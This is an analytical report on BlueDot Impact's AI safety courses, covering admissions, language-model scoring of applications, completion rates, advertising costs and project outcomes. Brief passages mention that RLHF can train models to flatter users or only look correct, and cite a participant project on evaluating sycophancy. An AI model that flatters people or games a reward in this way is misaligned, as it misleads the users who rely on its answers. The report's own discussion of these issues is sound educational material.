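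Other complaints were about the plans themselves. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that a couple of people found the later sessions repetitive because they kept using the same structures. He thought those structures taught the ideas well and did not plan to change them just for variety. Some participants and a facilitator said the governance discussion had focused too much on the United States, or had led people to assume Russia was a bad actor. In March, a few had found the calls rushed, and BlueDot cut some activities to leave more time for open discussion.

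In 2024, participants who asked AI models to explain difficult papers did so on their own initiative. BlueDot now suggests AI help in at least one exercise, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, in which participants can ask their cohort, friends or Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to critique their plan. This is less risky than relying on a model to explain a difficult paper, because participants know their own circumstances and can judge whether an objection is fair. BlueDot does not appear to run its own AI tutor.

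### What people remembered

BlueDot has tested participants' memory once, informally, by asking the interviewees from the June 2024 course to explain RLHF about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most gave an accurate but vague account. They knew that developers begin with a model trained on text from the internet, have people judge its responses, and train it to produce more of what those people like. They also understood that this can go wrong because people may prefer answers that flatter them or merely look correct. Some remembered the process by thinking back to a diagram from the course.

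Few could explain how people's judgements actually change the model. BlueDot Impact was looking for four steps:

1. People compare different responses to the same prompt.
2. Many comparisons produce a score for each response, much as chess results produce a rating for each player.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores.
4. They use the reward model to train the original one to give higher-scoring responses, often with a penalty for changing it too much.

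The outline is probably enough for a policy analyst who needs to follow a debate about AI safety, but an engineer who wants to work on RLHF would need the steps. Even this modest result may overstate what participants typically learned, because BlueDot interviewed only people who had stayed for the whole learning phase. BlueDot does not say how many people it interviewed or what they knew about RLHF beforehand. It also had no comparison group that did only the reading, so the interviews cannot show how much the discussions added.

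Jones judged the June course as a whole from these interviews, the written exercises, the projects and conversations with facilitators. He thought participants had learned the main techniques very well, but rated the course "okay, but not excellent" at motivating people and building their skills. Some participants had not grasped how serious catastrophic risks could be. Discussions helped only somewhat with critical thinking, and he suggested more deliberate practice. Most people's ability to tell a good research idea from a bad one had improved only from "poor" to "okay".

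## Who is admitted, and whether selection picks the right people

BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of applicants to its AGI Strategy course, although the course is free and anyone can study the materials alone. In an April 2026 post for applicants, it said that those admitted also get access to grants, one-to-one advice and a community of more than 8,000 people.

Frontier AI Governance requires no earlier course or technical qualification. For the project course, BlueDot Impact gives priority to graduates of Technical AI Safety but also considers people who can show equivalent knowledge.

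### How BlueDot reaches a decision

In 2024 BlueDot based most admissions decisions on applicants' answers to three open questions, with a slight preference for professionals. It raised the suggested length of each answer from four sentences to seven because some applicants felt unable to explain themselves in four. It also stopped asking which university applicants had attended, because this poorly predicted how well they would do.

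Each application to BlueDot received scores on several measures and then an overall rating of strong no, weak no, neutral, weak yes or strong yes (Jones, 2024, *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). BlueDot usually accepted people rated weak yes or strong yes, along with some rated neutral.

Staff used to score every application by hand. They then tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, for scoring, and Jones reports that AI could score applicants as accurately as people could if the criteria were clear enough. Staff still made every decision themselves, which took several tiring days of reading more than a thousand applications.

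The procedure is much the same today. BlueDot Impact's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since October, sets out four steps:

1. Staff work out which skills, experience and qualities suggest that someone will succeed on a course, and turn them into a numerical scoring guide.
2. They score a random sample of applications by hand to test the guide.
3. Language models score the incoming applications. Staff check that the models agree with the human scores on the sample, and continue to make random checks.
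4. A person reviews each applicant and decides, using the scores and any other information.

BlueDot flags applicants who score badly but might still suit the course. Applicants may also have a legal right to ask for a person to redo the scoring. Most of the accepted applicants BlueDot interviewed in 2024 had assumed the whole process was automatic.

The checks in step 3 show only that the models' ratings match the staff's. If the staff's ratings are poor at identifying good participants, the models' will be too. Jones also acknowledged in 2024 that BlueDot had not rigorously tested its safeguards against bias.

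### What BlueDot looks for

BlueDot Impact reviewed the governance applications it had rejected before mid-2024 and found that four mistakes accounted for 92% of them. The most common, at 37%, was a vague account of how the course would lead to useful work. Another 32% of rejected applicants had misunderstood the subject, 17% had plans with too many steps, and 6% had goals that contradicted each other.

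BlueDot illustrated these mistakes with invented applicants. A bank's lawyer who wants help complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is a poor fit, but a lawyer at the Irish authority that regulates Google, Meta and OpenAI is a good one. An actuary hoping to change careers is also a good fit, because he has talked to researchers, spent an afternoon estimating how much AI will add to cybersecurity risk, and identified places where he might apply. Someone who plans a degree in environmental policy, a few years in investment banking and a software start-up before turning to AI governance should probably apply later.

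In an older guide for applicants, BlueDot Impact mainly asked whether people cared about having a positive impact, could spare at least five hours a week, and were excited to work in a field where nobody knows the answers.

The 2026 post describes stricter criteria. BlueDot now looks for people who are already doing something, such as applying for jobs, going to events, building things, writing, or talking to people in the field. Applicants don't need a perfect plan, but "apply for fellowships" is too general, and BlueDot sees that line in dozens of applications every round. It suggests applicants ask themselves whether they are focused on frontier AI, whether they have a specific reason to take the course now, and whether they will act on it fully within six months.

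BlueDot gives credentials less weight than effort and progress. It has rejected people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with more modest job titles who were already making progress. It also treats the effort someone puts into an application as a sign of how they will behave in a discussion.

Six months is a short time for a professional with a notice period, a mortgage or a pending security clearance. BlueDot does not define acting "fully", so it is unclear whether an official who plans to use the course in her present job would qualify. The current course page invites experts "looking to redirect their skills", which suggests that BlueDot mostly has a change of work in mind. Choosing people who are already moving into the field also makes it harder to credit the course with their later careers.

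### How well the ratings predicted results

BlueDot has checked its own selection once in public, using the March 2024 alignment course. Jones compared participants who had received a "strong yes" with everyone else on three outcomes:

| Outcome | "Strong yes" | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator singled them out as especially promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
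| Highly engaged (missed at most one session) | 28% | 30% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time if the ratings made no difference. Even that result is fragile, because three independent comparisons have about a 14% chance of producing at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold by luck alone. Facilitators also varied a good deal in how they used the option, and they singled out 11% of the "strong yes" group.

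Jones suspected that two effects were cancelling each other out. In interviews, the highest-rated participants were often keener to learn and to enter the field, but they were also busier. Many of them had senior jobs or many other commitments, and some saw no need for a course project because they were already doing similar work for their employer. One participant in national security did a project at work but could not show it to BlueDot. If Jones is right, attendance and projects are poor measures of the people BlueDot most wants to reach, because a low score on either may only reflect a demanding job.

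His other evidence that the ratings had some predictive power is weaker than it looks, because he automatically counted everyone rated "strong yes" as a strong participant. People rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of those he classed as strong participants, and that share would have been below 25% even if the ratings had predicted nothing.

He also noticed that strong participants had written clear applications, and planned to use writing quality to decide borderline cases. This link is partly circular, because participants could count as strong by producing a high-quality project, and clear writing was one of the criteria for project quality. Writing quality is also a less useful signal now that any applicant can have a chatbot tidy up their answers.

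The comparison also includes only applicants who were admitted. The ratings might do little to separate good applicants from very good ones and still be useful for turning away people who would have gained nothing. BlueDot could test this by admitting some borderline applicants at random and seeing how they do, but it does not appear to have tried this or to have published a similar check of its 2026 criteria.

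### Where participants come from

In March 2024, about 51% of applicants to the course and 60% of those accepted came through recommendations, so a recommended applicant was roughly 1.4 times as likely to get in as other applicants. Of all accepted participants, 20% came through the effective altruism community and 15% through 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in that movement. Another 20% had a recommendation that fitted no category, and 5% came through a few AI safety organisations, programmes and video makers.

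Jones published partial results for several sources. A dash means that he gave no figure.

| Source | Accepted | Dropped out | Highly engaged | High-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole course | – | 17% | 30% | – |
| Organic (unpaid) search | – | 7% | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | – | – | 16% |
| LessWrong | 63% | – | – | 30% |
| Rational Animations | 15% | 9% | 45% | some |
| LinkedIn adverts | 14% | 33% | 33% | none |

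Users of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, often write up small research projects, which may explain their results. Many applicants who came through Rational Animations, which makes animated explainer videos, were unsuitable, but those admitted stayed and attended unusually well, so selection seems to have worked for this group. Applicants from LinkedIn adverts were accepted at almost the same rate, and those admitted had the highest dropout rate, though very few people came that way.

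BlueDot didn't consider the source of an application when judging it. Jones thought people from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong did well partly because they already shared BlueDot's view of AI safety and had considered how they might contribute. This is useful preparation for the course, but a form asking about someone's "path to impact" also favours people who know the phrase. A hospital manager or civil servant with equally useful skills may never have had to describe a career in those terms.

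### What it costs to advertise

Advertising is BlueDot's way of reaching people outside its own network. The March campaign produced no strong participants. For the June 2024 alignment course, BlueDot tried five platforms and mostly targeted software and machine learning professionals. Jones gives these costs:

| Platform | Per application | Per accepted applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £76 | £228 |
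| Twitter | £137 | £345 |
| Blind | £805 | none accepted |
| Reddit | £1,575 | none accepted |
| DEV Community | no applications | none accepted |

BlueDot spent £228 to find each participant on LinkedIn, about two fifths of the £550 it expected to spend per student that year. The £228 figure counts everyone accepted, including people who later left. If LinkedIn recruits had dropped out at the March rate of 33%, BlueDot would have spent about £340 for each one who stayed.

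These costs are estimates because people often hear about a course in more than one way. According to BlueDot Impact, someone who clicked a LinkedIn advert but had already heard of the course from a friend might count as 0.7 of a LinkedIn applicant. Some applicants wrote only "LinkedIn" on the form, which could mean an advert, a post or a message. BlueDot Impact later worked out that paid adverts accounted for at least 32% of those answers.

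Applicants who were cheap to recruit were not always strong candidates. BlueDot Impact found that university students cost much less to reach than professionals but were weaker participants, and did not advertise to them in June. The August 2024 governance course drew more than 1,100 applications. A LinkedIn advert promoting its certificate brought in the cheapest applicants but had one of the lowest acceptance rates. BlueDot thought the advert was worth running again with better targeting. About 15% of the people accepted onto the course came through paid adverts.

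### Applicants from poorer countries

Among the March 2024 participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% of the strong participants came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the rest.

Jones suggested several possible reasons. People in richer countries may arrive with more training in reasoning and writing, or have more time and money for a project. They also tend to have better internet connections and equipment. Poor sound affects everyone on a call, so BlueDot offered to pay for microphones. Seven people claimed a total of £261, but Jones does not say where they lived.

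He decided against using an applicant's country in admissions because it would be unfair and could increase inequality, and because BlueDot might be able to deal with the underlying problems directly. But leaving country off the scoring guide does not remove the disadvantage of applying from some countries. In 2025 BlueDot Impact required fast-track participants to have a reliable connection, a webcam and English good enough for technical discussion. The 2026 emphasis on action may add to the disadvantage, since it is much easier to go to AI safety events and meet people in the field in London or San Francisco than in Lusaka.

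### Everyone good, or only good people

BlueDot's staff have debated whether to make sure that everyone good can take the course or that only good people do. BlueDot should accept doubtful applicants if it wants to include everyone good, because rejecting a strong applicant is then the worse mistake, but it should reject doubtful applicants if it wants only good people.

Until 2024, BlueDot had too few facilitators to admit everyone it wanted, and the Teaching Fellow role was partly meant to add places. Money is probably not the main obstacle to admitting more people now. At the 2026 rate of $150 a session for an additional cohort, five sessions of AGI Strategy cost $750 in facilitator pay, or about $94 a person in a cohort of eight.

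A generous admissions policy probably affects the other participants most, because their discussions suffer when people drop out or arrive unprepared. It also gives staff more people to chase and reschedule.

A strict policy leads BlueDot to reject some people it would have wanted. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants (he does not say how many) and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. They had shown strong skills in their applications, and their LinkedIn profiles suggested that they were now seriously trying to enter AI safety or had already done so. These cases are also evidence that rejection did not stop these applicants from pursuing the field.

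After the June 2024 course, BlueDot considered tightening admissions further by taking only people who were already good at critical thinking, writing and judging research ideas. The course would then have given them motivation and knowledge of the field. BlueDot did not adopt the idea because few applicants would have qualified and the courses would have had to change considerably.

Rejected applicants can still use the curriculum. Dillan, who has a non-technical background, applied for an AGI Strategy cohort in 2026 and did not get in. He instead organised two online reading groups on the same material, partly to practise facilitating. Each group met for an hour a day from 31 August to 4 September. Participants did not have to pass BlueDot's selection, but they had no trained facilitator and got half the discussion time of its intensive course.

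## How many people finish

On BlueDot's alignment course of March 2024, 74% of participants attended the last discussion of the learning phase and 36% submitted a project. Both figures come from Jones, and BlueDot could fairly have called either one its completion rate. With the dropout and engagement figures in Jones's review of admissions, the same round has five possible rates:

| Test | Share of participants |
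|---|---|
| Did not drop out | 83% |
| Attended the last learning session | 74% |
| Attended the last project session | 39% |
| Submitted a project | 36% |
| Missed at most one session | 30% |

Jones does not say what counted as dropping out, but the criterion must have been lenient. Only 17% of participants dropped out, but 61% missed the last project session, so at least 44% missed it while still officially on the course.

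BlueDot most often reports attendance at the last learning session, which is easy to count but ignores attendance in earlier weeks. This measure includes someone who skipped three discussions but came to the final one, and excludes someone who attended the first six and then caught flu. The share of people who attended most of the sessions would be a better measure of how much of the course they took in, but BlueDot has not published it.

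The strictest test may be too strict for people with jobs. Jones counted a missed session as an absence even if the person covered the same unit with another cohort that week. If he used the same count for this test, a nurse who switched cohorts twice because of her shifts but never missed a unit would have failed.

### Offers, confirmations and attendance

The completion rate also depends on who counts as a participant. Suppose BlueDot offers places to 400 people. Of these, 340 confirm by sending their weekly availability, 316 attend at least one session, and 240 are still in the course by the last learning session.

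| People counted | Number | Share at the last learning session |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered a place | 400 | 60% |
| Everyone who confirmed | 340 | 71% |
| Everyone who attended at least once | 316 | 76% |

The 316 people are 93% of those who confirmed, the same share that reached the icebreaker in March 2024. The other numbers are invented. Two courses could therefore report completion rates 16 points apart even if they kept participants equally well.

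BlueDot's own figures depend on whether they include people who never came. Jones found that professionals on the March course attended 7.6 sessions on average, or 8.5 excluding those who never came. For undergraduates, the averages were 5.9 and 7.6. The ratios between these averages imply that about 11% of professionals and 22% of undergraduates never attended a session. Both shares are well above the 7% of confirmed participants who missed their icebreaker, which suggests that the lower averages include people who accepted a place but never confirmed it.

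Jones does not say which group his 74% covers. If it covers people who confirmed, about 80% of those who came at least once were still there for the last learning session. If it covers only people who came at least once, the figure is 74%.

According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, it made 342 offers for the 2022 alignment course but had no reliable record of who then attended. Its later figures for that round are therefore shares of all 342, including anyone who never joined a call.

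### Attendance from 2023 to 2024

BlueDot has published attendance at the last learning session for four courses, all in reviews by Jones.

| Course | Attended the last learning session | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, early 2023 | 44% | staff estimate |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | recorded attendance |
| Alignment, March 2024 | 74%, later given as 71% | recorded attendance |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | recorded attendance |

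The rise from 44% to 74% may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure comes from a time when BlueDot Impact had only patchy reports from participants. Facilitators on the 2022 course could record attendance in a form after each session, but they mostly ignored it. If staff treated missing reports as absences when they made the 2023 estimate, it would be too low. Jones calls it BlueDot's best estimate but does not explain how staff reached it.

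The pandemics course is the first with a firm figure, but its health and biology professionals may have differed from people learning about AI alignment in how busy or interested they were. The figures for the three courses with recorded attendance range only from 62% to 74%, and the most recent falls in the middle, so they don't show a clear trend.

Jones gave the March 2024 attendance figure as 74% in the July review and 71% in the October review, without explaining the change. BlueDot adding about 4% more participants to the total could explain the difference, if the number who attended stayed the same. Attendance fell by either four or seven points from March to June, depending on which March figure is right.

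Jones blamed the drop on June's extra learning session, but his earlier review gives another reason to doubt this. In March, attendance fell by one percentage point between the sixth and seventh sessions, from 75% to 74%, and Jones used this to argue that having one session fewer than earlier courses had made little difference. By the same reasoning, one more session should have lowered attendance by about a point. The June learning phase also ran through July and much of August, when many people take holidays, which could explain a drop of this size just as well.

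When people drop out, those who stay have fewer others on the call. A cohort that starts with eight would have about six people left at a 74% completion rate, five at 67%, and three or four at 44%.

### When people leave

Most of the drop in attendance during the March learning phase came before the sixth session. Attendance then held steady until the project phase began, when it fell from 74% to 54% in a single week. By the last project session it was 39%.

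BlueDot had moved people into new cohorts at that point, and several facilitators blamed the move. One said the project cohorts were much less engaged and lost far more people. But the work also changed that week, from reading and discussion to an independent project, so the move may not have caused the whole drop. Attendance also understates how many people were still working, because some met their facilitator individually, which suited them better, or skipped some sessions to work on their projects.

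Less is known about why people left during the learning phase, since none of the dropouts BlueDot invited to an interview replied. Many people who missed their icebreaker did write to explain, citing problems such as a storm that cut off the internet or a flight delayed by several hours. These problems explain why someone would miss a single call better than they explain why someone would leave the course.

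### Professionals, undergraduates and school students

People with jobs might seem the most likely to fall behind, but in March 2024 Jones found that professionals had the best attendance.

| Career stage | Sessions attended | Excluding people who never came | Absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| High-school students | 4.5 | – | 3.4 |

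The course had an icebreaker, seven learning sessions and four project sessions. Professionals who came at least once therefore attended either 71% or 77% of the sessions, depending on whether Jones counted the icebreaker.

Professionals attended 1.7 more sessions than undergraduates when everyone is counted, and 0.9 more among those who attended at least once. About half of the gap therefore comes from more undergraduates never starting, and the rest from those who started coming less often.

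Jones suggests that professionals have more regular schedules than undergraduates, whose commitments change from term to term and week to week. This fits the undergraduates' higher absences and the disproportionate number of cohort switches that staff had to arrange for them by hand. However, high-school students had the worst attendance despite having some of the most regular timetables, so regular hours probably help without being the main reason.

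He also suggests that professionals who sign up for an online course may be more serious about it than the average undergraduate, which would explain why they were only half as likely to fail to start. The high-school students again don't fit this explanation. BlueDot had admitted only a few, set a very high bar, and tried to choose those who seemed committed. A couple of them did well and submitted reasonable projects, but as a group they missed more sessions than anyone. Either an application form is a poor way to detect commitment in teenagers, or they missed sessions for other reasons.

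Finally, he suggests that experienced people are better at turning up where and when they should. The order of the three groups fits this explanation, but also any other based on something that changes with age, such as how much control people have over their evenings.

Exams are another possible reason, because the course's sessions ran from early March until about the end of May, when many students are revising. But exams cannot be the whole reason, because BlueDot had similar trouble with undergraduates on the pandemics course, which began in October.

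The absence figures also exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they count a switch to another cohort as an absence. Undergraduates who switched often would have had high totals even if they made up every session. The attendance averages do not have this flaw, and they are still much higher for professionals.

Professionals with unpredictable hours may never apply, or may be left out of the count when BlueDot cannot find them a cohort, so none of this shows that having a job makes a course easier to finish.

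The order was different for projects. PhD students were the most likely to produce one that BlueDot rated as high-quality, at 27%, while postdoctoral researchers and professors were the least likely, at 6%. Those projects had to be new, well explained, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety. Jones thought PhD students did well because the work resembles a PhD and because they have the most flexible time. The resemblance should also have helped postdocs and professors, who do research for a living, so flexible time is the better explanation. Senior researchers may also have less use for a course project, like the senior professionals who told BlueDot they were already doing similar work in their jobs.

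The gap may also be mostly luck. Jones does not give the size of either group, but the percentages would fit one good project among 17 postdocs and professors (6%) and four among 15 PhD students (27%). If the groups were that small, chance alone would put PhD students at least that far ahead about one time in eight. Jones nevertheless planned to give PhD students priority in the next round, keep favouring professionals, and favour undergraduates less.

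### What BlueDot tried

Under BlueDot Impact's older attendance rules, people who missed discussions might get a formal written warning but would be removed only in very rare cases. Staff removed inactive people by hand and were not especially quick to do it. In March 2024, BlueDot introduced software that removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row.

Jones found no clear benefit from the software. He had no attendance records from an earlier alignment course to compare with, so he looked at the project phase, when many people had stopped coming. If the software was working, it should have removed those people after their second missed project session, and absences should have dropped sharply in the third session, but they fell by only 3%.

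The bug that wrongly removed some people may have hidden the effect, especially if the software also kept others it should have removed. Participants who had done nothing wrong got emails removing them from the course, and staff had to sort out the confusion. Very few people complained after being removed for genuine absences, and Jones still thought working software would have helped.

Jones's count of absences leaves out the later sessions of anyone who has left the course, so removing an inactive person automatically lowers it. Even a sharp fall in absences would therefore not have shown that more people were staying. To learn whether the rule kept people coming, BlueDot would have had to compare attendance with and without it, as a share of everyone who started.

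Disbanding small cohorts has a similar limit. Staff regularly checked each group's past and expected attendance, then either moved people into poorly attended groups or closed those groups. BlueDot Impact says this keeps participants among engaged peers. It makes the remaining groups bigger, but it also forces some of the most reliable people to change their meeting time, and BlueDot has not published how many of them stayed after the move.

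Some of the measures made sessions easier to attend. Participants liked getting calendar invitations, although BlueDot had to resend some to people using Microsoft 365. When the course website failed to load just before sessions, BlueDot added the joining links to the invitations and to Slack, the chat service it uses for courses. Both changes remove an obvious reason for missing a call and take little effort, so they were probably worth making, though BlueDot did not measure their effect.

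The microphone grants offer slightly more evidence. Jones checked on some of the people who used them and found they had stayed engaged. But only seven people claimed one, and someone who buys a microphone for a course probably already intends to finish it.

BlueDot may gain more from admitting different people than from any of this. Jones considered asking high-school applicants to complete the first session's reading and exercises before confirming their places. This would raise the completion rate by keeping out people unlikely to finish, but he acknowledged that it could also lead BlueDot to reject good applicants.

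### Who gets a certificate

Participants in the March 2024 course could earn a certificate without doing a project if they attended almost all of the learning sessions. Those who attended only most of the sessions also had to submit a project that BlueDot rated as moderate or high quality.

Jones does not say how many sessions counted as "almost all" or "most", or how many people received certificates. BlueDot settled the rule for certificates late in the course, after participants had begun to ask, and most of the messages it received about certificates were questions about who qualified. Jones thought publishing the rule earlier might have motivated people. In early July 2024, BlueDot had still not published a rule for the next round, which was already under way.

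The five-day governance course of early 2025 had a simpler, stricter rule, which required participants to attend all five discussions. On the current AGI Strategy page, BlueDot Impact promises a digital certificate to participants who "complete the course" but doesn't define completion. Its website guide lists a separate attendance policy, which anyone who needs the certificate for an employer should read before starting.

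The certificate mostly records attendance. Under the March rule, a participant who attended nearly every learning session could earn one without having any work assessed.

### Compared with open online courses

Jones compared BlueDot's 74% completion rate with rates for massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join. He cited another source's ranges of 2% to 15% for eight-week courses and 1% to 8% for twelve-week ones, and added that newer studies suggest the rates fell between 2012 and 2019. BlueDot's rate is about five times the highest of these figures.

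The comparison favours BlueDot for two reasons. Its 74% requires only attending a call, whereas completing an open course usually means passing its tests or earning its certificate. Also, anyone can enrol in an open course out of curiosity and never open it, while BlueDot counts only people who have applied, been selected and submitted their availability.

A rough adjustment is to count everyone who applied. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* gives a rejection rate of more than half, and in a similar post BlueDot Impact puts it at about 75% for Frontier AI Governance. Applying these 2026 rates to the March 2024 results gives:

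| Share of applicants accepted | Attend the last learning session | Submit a project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% of applicants | 18% of applicants |
| 25% | about 19% of applicants | 9% of applicants |

After this adjustment, attendance is still above 15%, the top of the range for eight-week courses. Project submission, which is closer to passing an assessment, is just above that range or inside it. The adjustment understates BlueDot's completion rate, because some of the people it rejected would have finished. But the comparison still favors BlueDot in one respect, because applying takes more effort than enrolling in an open course. BlueDot's advantage is probably real, but much smaller than five to one.

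Research on online degrees also suggests that how people enter a course has a large effect on whether they finish. Joyner (2022), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied retention in both the individual courses and the whole of a degree programme modelled on open online courses. Retention was far higher than in open courses, but notably lower than in traditional in-person programmes. Degree students also study online and at scale, but they have enrolled in an accredited programme and would lose a qualification by dropping out. Online teaching therefore cannot be the only reason that so few people finish open courses.

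Joyner's result makes it less likely that BlueDot's small cohorts explain the whole difference. Participants say the weekly call makes them do the reading, and this probably keeps some of them going. But BlueDot also selects its participants, and selection alone could raise completion far above that of an open course. To separate the two effects, BlueDot could randomly assign accepted applicants to join a cohort or study the same material alone, then compare how many in each group finished the reading.

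Jones also compared BlueDot with university tutorials, where he estimated attendance at about 30% to 60%. Tutorials are a closer match for a weekly discussion group, and BlueDot compares well with them, but university students can often skip a tutorial and still pass the exam, while BlueDot's participants have little else to attend. BlueDot's 17% dropout rate is higher than the 6.5% withdrawal rate from full-length courses at community colleges in Tennessee, where students had credits at stake.

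### The 2025 and 2026 courses

BlueDot does not appear to have published any completion rates for its 2025 or 2026 courses, part-time or intensive. The 2024 figures are a poor guide to current rates because the courses have changed so much since then.

A shorter course should have a higher completion rate even if it is no better at keeping people. Suppose 4% of the remaining participants leave each week. Then 82% are left after five weeks and 72% after eight. AGI Strategy now has five sessions and no project phase, so BlueDot could report a completion rate ten points higher than in 2024 without having become better at keeping participants.

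Stricter admissions should also raise the completion rate. BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants (76%) to its 2022 alignment course, but it now rejects most applicants to AGI Strategy and favours people already moving into the field. They have more reason to finish than people who are merely curious.

Completion is harder to predict for the intensive format, because there is less time for something to go wrong but a missed day is harder to make up. A simple comparison with the part-time format's completion rate would also be misleading, because people choose their format and those who can free up a whole week may be more determined.

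Without a current completion rate, nobody outside BlueDot can work out how many of the 12,000 people it has trained finished a course. If all of them started one and the 2024 attendance rates applied throughout, between 8,000 and 9,000 would have attended their course's last learning session.

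## Projects: from a final phase to a separate course

BlueDot Impact wants participants to do some research themselves because it thinks people find it hard to transfer skills from one kind of work to another. Ngo's 2021 curriculum already ended with several weeks of projects, although BlueDot says it first tried them in the early 2023 alignment round. Those 2023 projects were often closer to career planning than to research. BlueDot decided it had run them badly and changed the format.

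A project also gives participants something to show an employer. Jones writes that hiring managers often find that people trying to enter AI safety lack critical thinking, clear writing, and the ability to tell a good research idea from a bad one. A finished project is better evidence of these skills than a certificate of attendance.

Finally, a project lets participants find out whether they like the work without committing much time. A software engineer who spends four weekends on an experiment and hates it finds this out before quitting her job.

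### How many people submit one

The share of participants who submit a project has risen with each alignment course for which BlueDot has published figures. The table also includes the pandemics course of October 2023.

| Course | Submitted a project | Submissions per 100 people at the last learning session |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, early 2023 | 17% | about 39 |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 25% | about 40 |
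| Alignment, March 2024 | 36% | about 49 |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 50% | about 75 |

The last column is the submission rate divided by attendance at the last learning session. It is approximate because some people may have submitted a project without attending that session. It shows that the June improvement came during the project phase, since a smaller share of participants reached the end of the learning phase in June than in March.

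The 17% is the least certain figure, because BlueDot may have counted people who never joined a call. The March figure could be slightly low, because Jones expected late submissions to add one to three percentage points.

### How BlueDot judged quality

Judges rated 42% of the March submissions and 56% of the June submissions as high-quality. Multiplying by the submission rates gives the share of all participants who produced high-quality work:

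- March 2024: 36% × 42% = 15%
- June 2024: 50% × 56% = 28%

If the judges had rated only 42% of the June projects as high-quality, the June result would have been 21%. About half of the 13-point rise therefore comes from more people submitting, and the other half depends on the ratings.

The ratings are hard to compare because BlueDot changed its judges. In March it relied on staff, facilitators and people it knew. For June it advertised for paid judges, tested applicants on a sample project, and had those it hired score submissions against a set of criteria. Jones does not report having the new judges rescore any March projects, which would have shown whether they were more generous than the March judges.

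BlueDot also told the June participants about the criteria earlier and more prominently, so they had a better idea of what the judges wanted. Jones thought their writing was only slightly better than in March. This makes it less likely that better work explains the whole rise in ratings.

The 15% for March is also above the 12% to 14% in his admissions review, perhaps because he used a different count of participants.

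BlueDot accepted many kinds of projects. *AI Alignment project prize categories*, published under AI Safety Fundamentals, the name BlueDot then used for its AI courses, lists £1,150 in cash prizes for the March round. Participants could win £200 for planning a new organisation and taking the first steps to set it up, for an interactive website or game, or for a governance project. The prizes for research on interpretability and on supervising AI systems were £100 each.

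### Why people stopped coming in March 2024

Attendance fell from 74% to 54% at the start of the March project phase, so more than a quarter of those who had been attending did not come back the following week.

Jones later called rearranging the cohorts at that point a mistake. One facilitator said participants had formed a bond in their original cohorts that would have kept them involved. A participant disliked having to both change meeting time and join a new team. Only 2% of responses to the end-of-course survey mentioned the change, but people who left because of it were probably less likely to answer.

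Participants had other reasons to give up. Several asked about projects before BlueDot had properly planned them, and BlueDot had no earlier alignment projects to show as examples. Facilitators thought many suggested ideas were too ambitious for newcomers, which made projects overrun and may have discouraged people. Some participants could not find the submission form.

Attendance also fell sharply on the pandemics course, from 62% at the last learning session to 35% at the last project session. That course kept 56% of the people who had reached the end of the learning phase, compared with 53% in March, when attendance ended at 39%. Jones does not say whether BlueDot also rearranged the pandemics cohorts, so the comparison cannot show how much the move hurt attendance.

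### What changed in June

BlueDot made several changes for the June project phase:

- Participants stayed in the cohort they already knew.
- They received one template for proposing a project and another for writing it up.
- They set goals and reported on their progress at each check-in.
- They had clearer instructions to give one another feedback.
- They could look at the best projects from March.

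Jones thinks these changes probably explain the better results but is uncertain which of them mattered. BlueDot made them all at once, so the June figures don't isolate the effect of each. The participants were also different, and the extra week of reading may have led some people to leave before the project phase who would otherwise have given up during it.

There is slightly more evidence for keeping cohorts together, because BlueDot had already done so on its April 2024 governance course. Jones reports that an early analysis suggested more people continued into the project phase, but he gives no figures, and the governance course was a different course. The goal-setting probably helped too. In both alignment rounds, participants said the main benefit of the project sessions was having to meet a goal, more than getting feedback. BlueDot could have tested the templates by giving them to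 a random half of the cohorts.

### Too little time

Some June participants and a facilitator said that 20 hours was too short for a substantive project, and that a beginner would need longer for several of the ideas on BlueDot's own list. Twenty hours is two and a half working days, and a newcomer can easily spend one of them getting the code to run. Participants often had problems of this kind and wanted more help, which their cohort could not always provide because others were working on different subjects.

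The time limit also affected what people studied. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, a project from a later round, andrejfsantos (2025) wrote that lack of time had led to simplifications in the research.

### Small grants in 2024

Money was an obstacle for some projects, since running experiments on AI models can mean renting computers or paying for each use of a model. In April 2024 BlueDot began offering grants to participants and facilitators who could not reasonably afford what their project needed, as described in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*. Participants paid first and claimed the money back with receipts.

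Jones reports that grants for the March course ranged from £50 to £2,000. The median request was £267 and the median award was £200. BlueDot approved 93% of applications, in about seven hours on average. It expected the whole scheme to cost about £2,250, including up to £250 of staff time.

Most applicants said that without a grant they would drop the project or do a much more limited one. They had an incentive to say so because they wanted the money, but two of the funded projects later won prizes. One participant benefited without applying. The scheme prompted them to work out the cost of running some open models, which they had assumed would be thousands of pounds, and they found it was about £10.

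### The Technical AI Safety Project Sprint

Project work in AI safety now has its own course, BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety Project Sprint. BlueDot advertised it at 30 hours in its July 2026 website guide but had cut it to 25 by late November, according to its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. With the shorter sprint, the full three-course technical route takes about 80 hours.

Participants mostly work on their own. They post regular updates and join a one-hour call each week with about eight others and an AI safety expert, who helps them choose a manageable question and deal with problems. They need to be comfortable writing code, but people who are not can do a written project instead, such as a blog post on ways they could contribute to AI safety.

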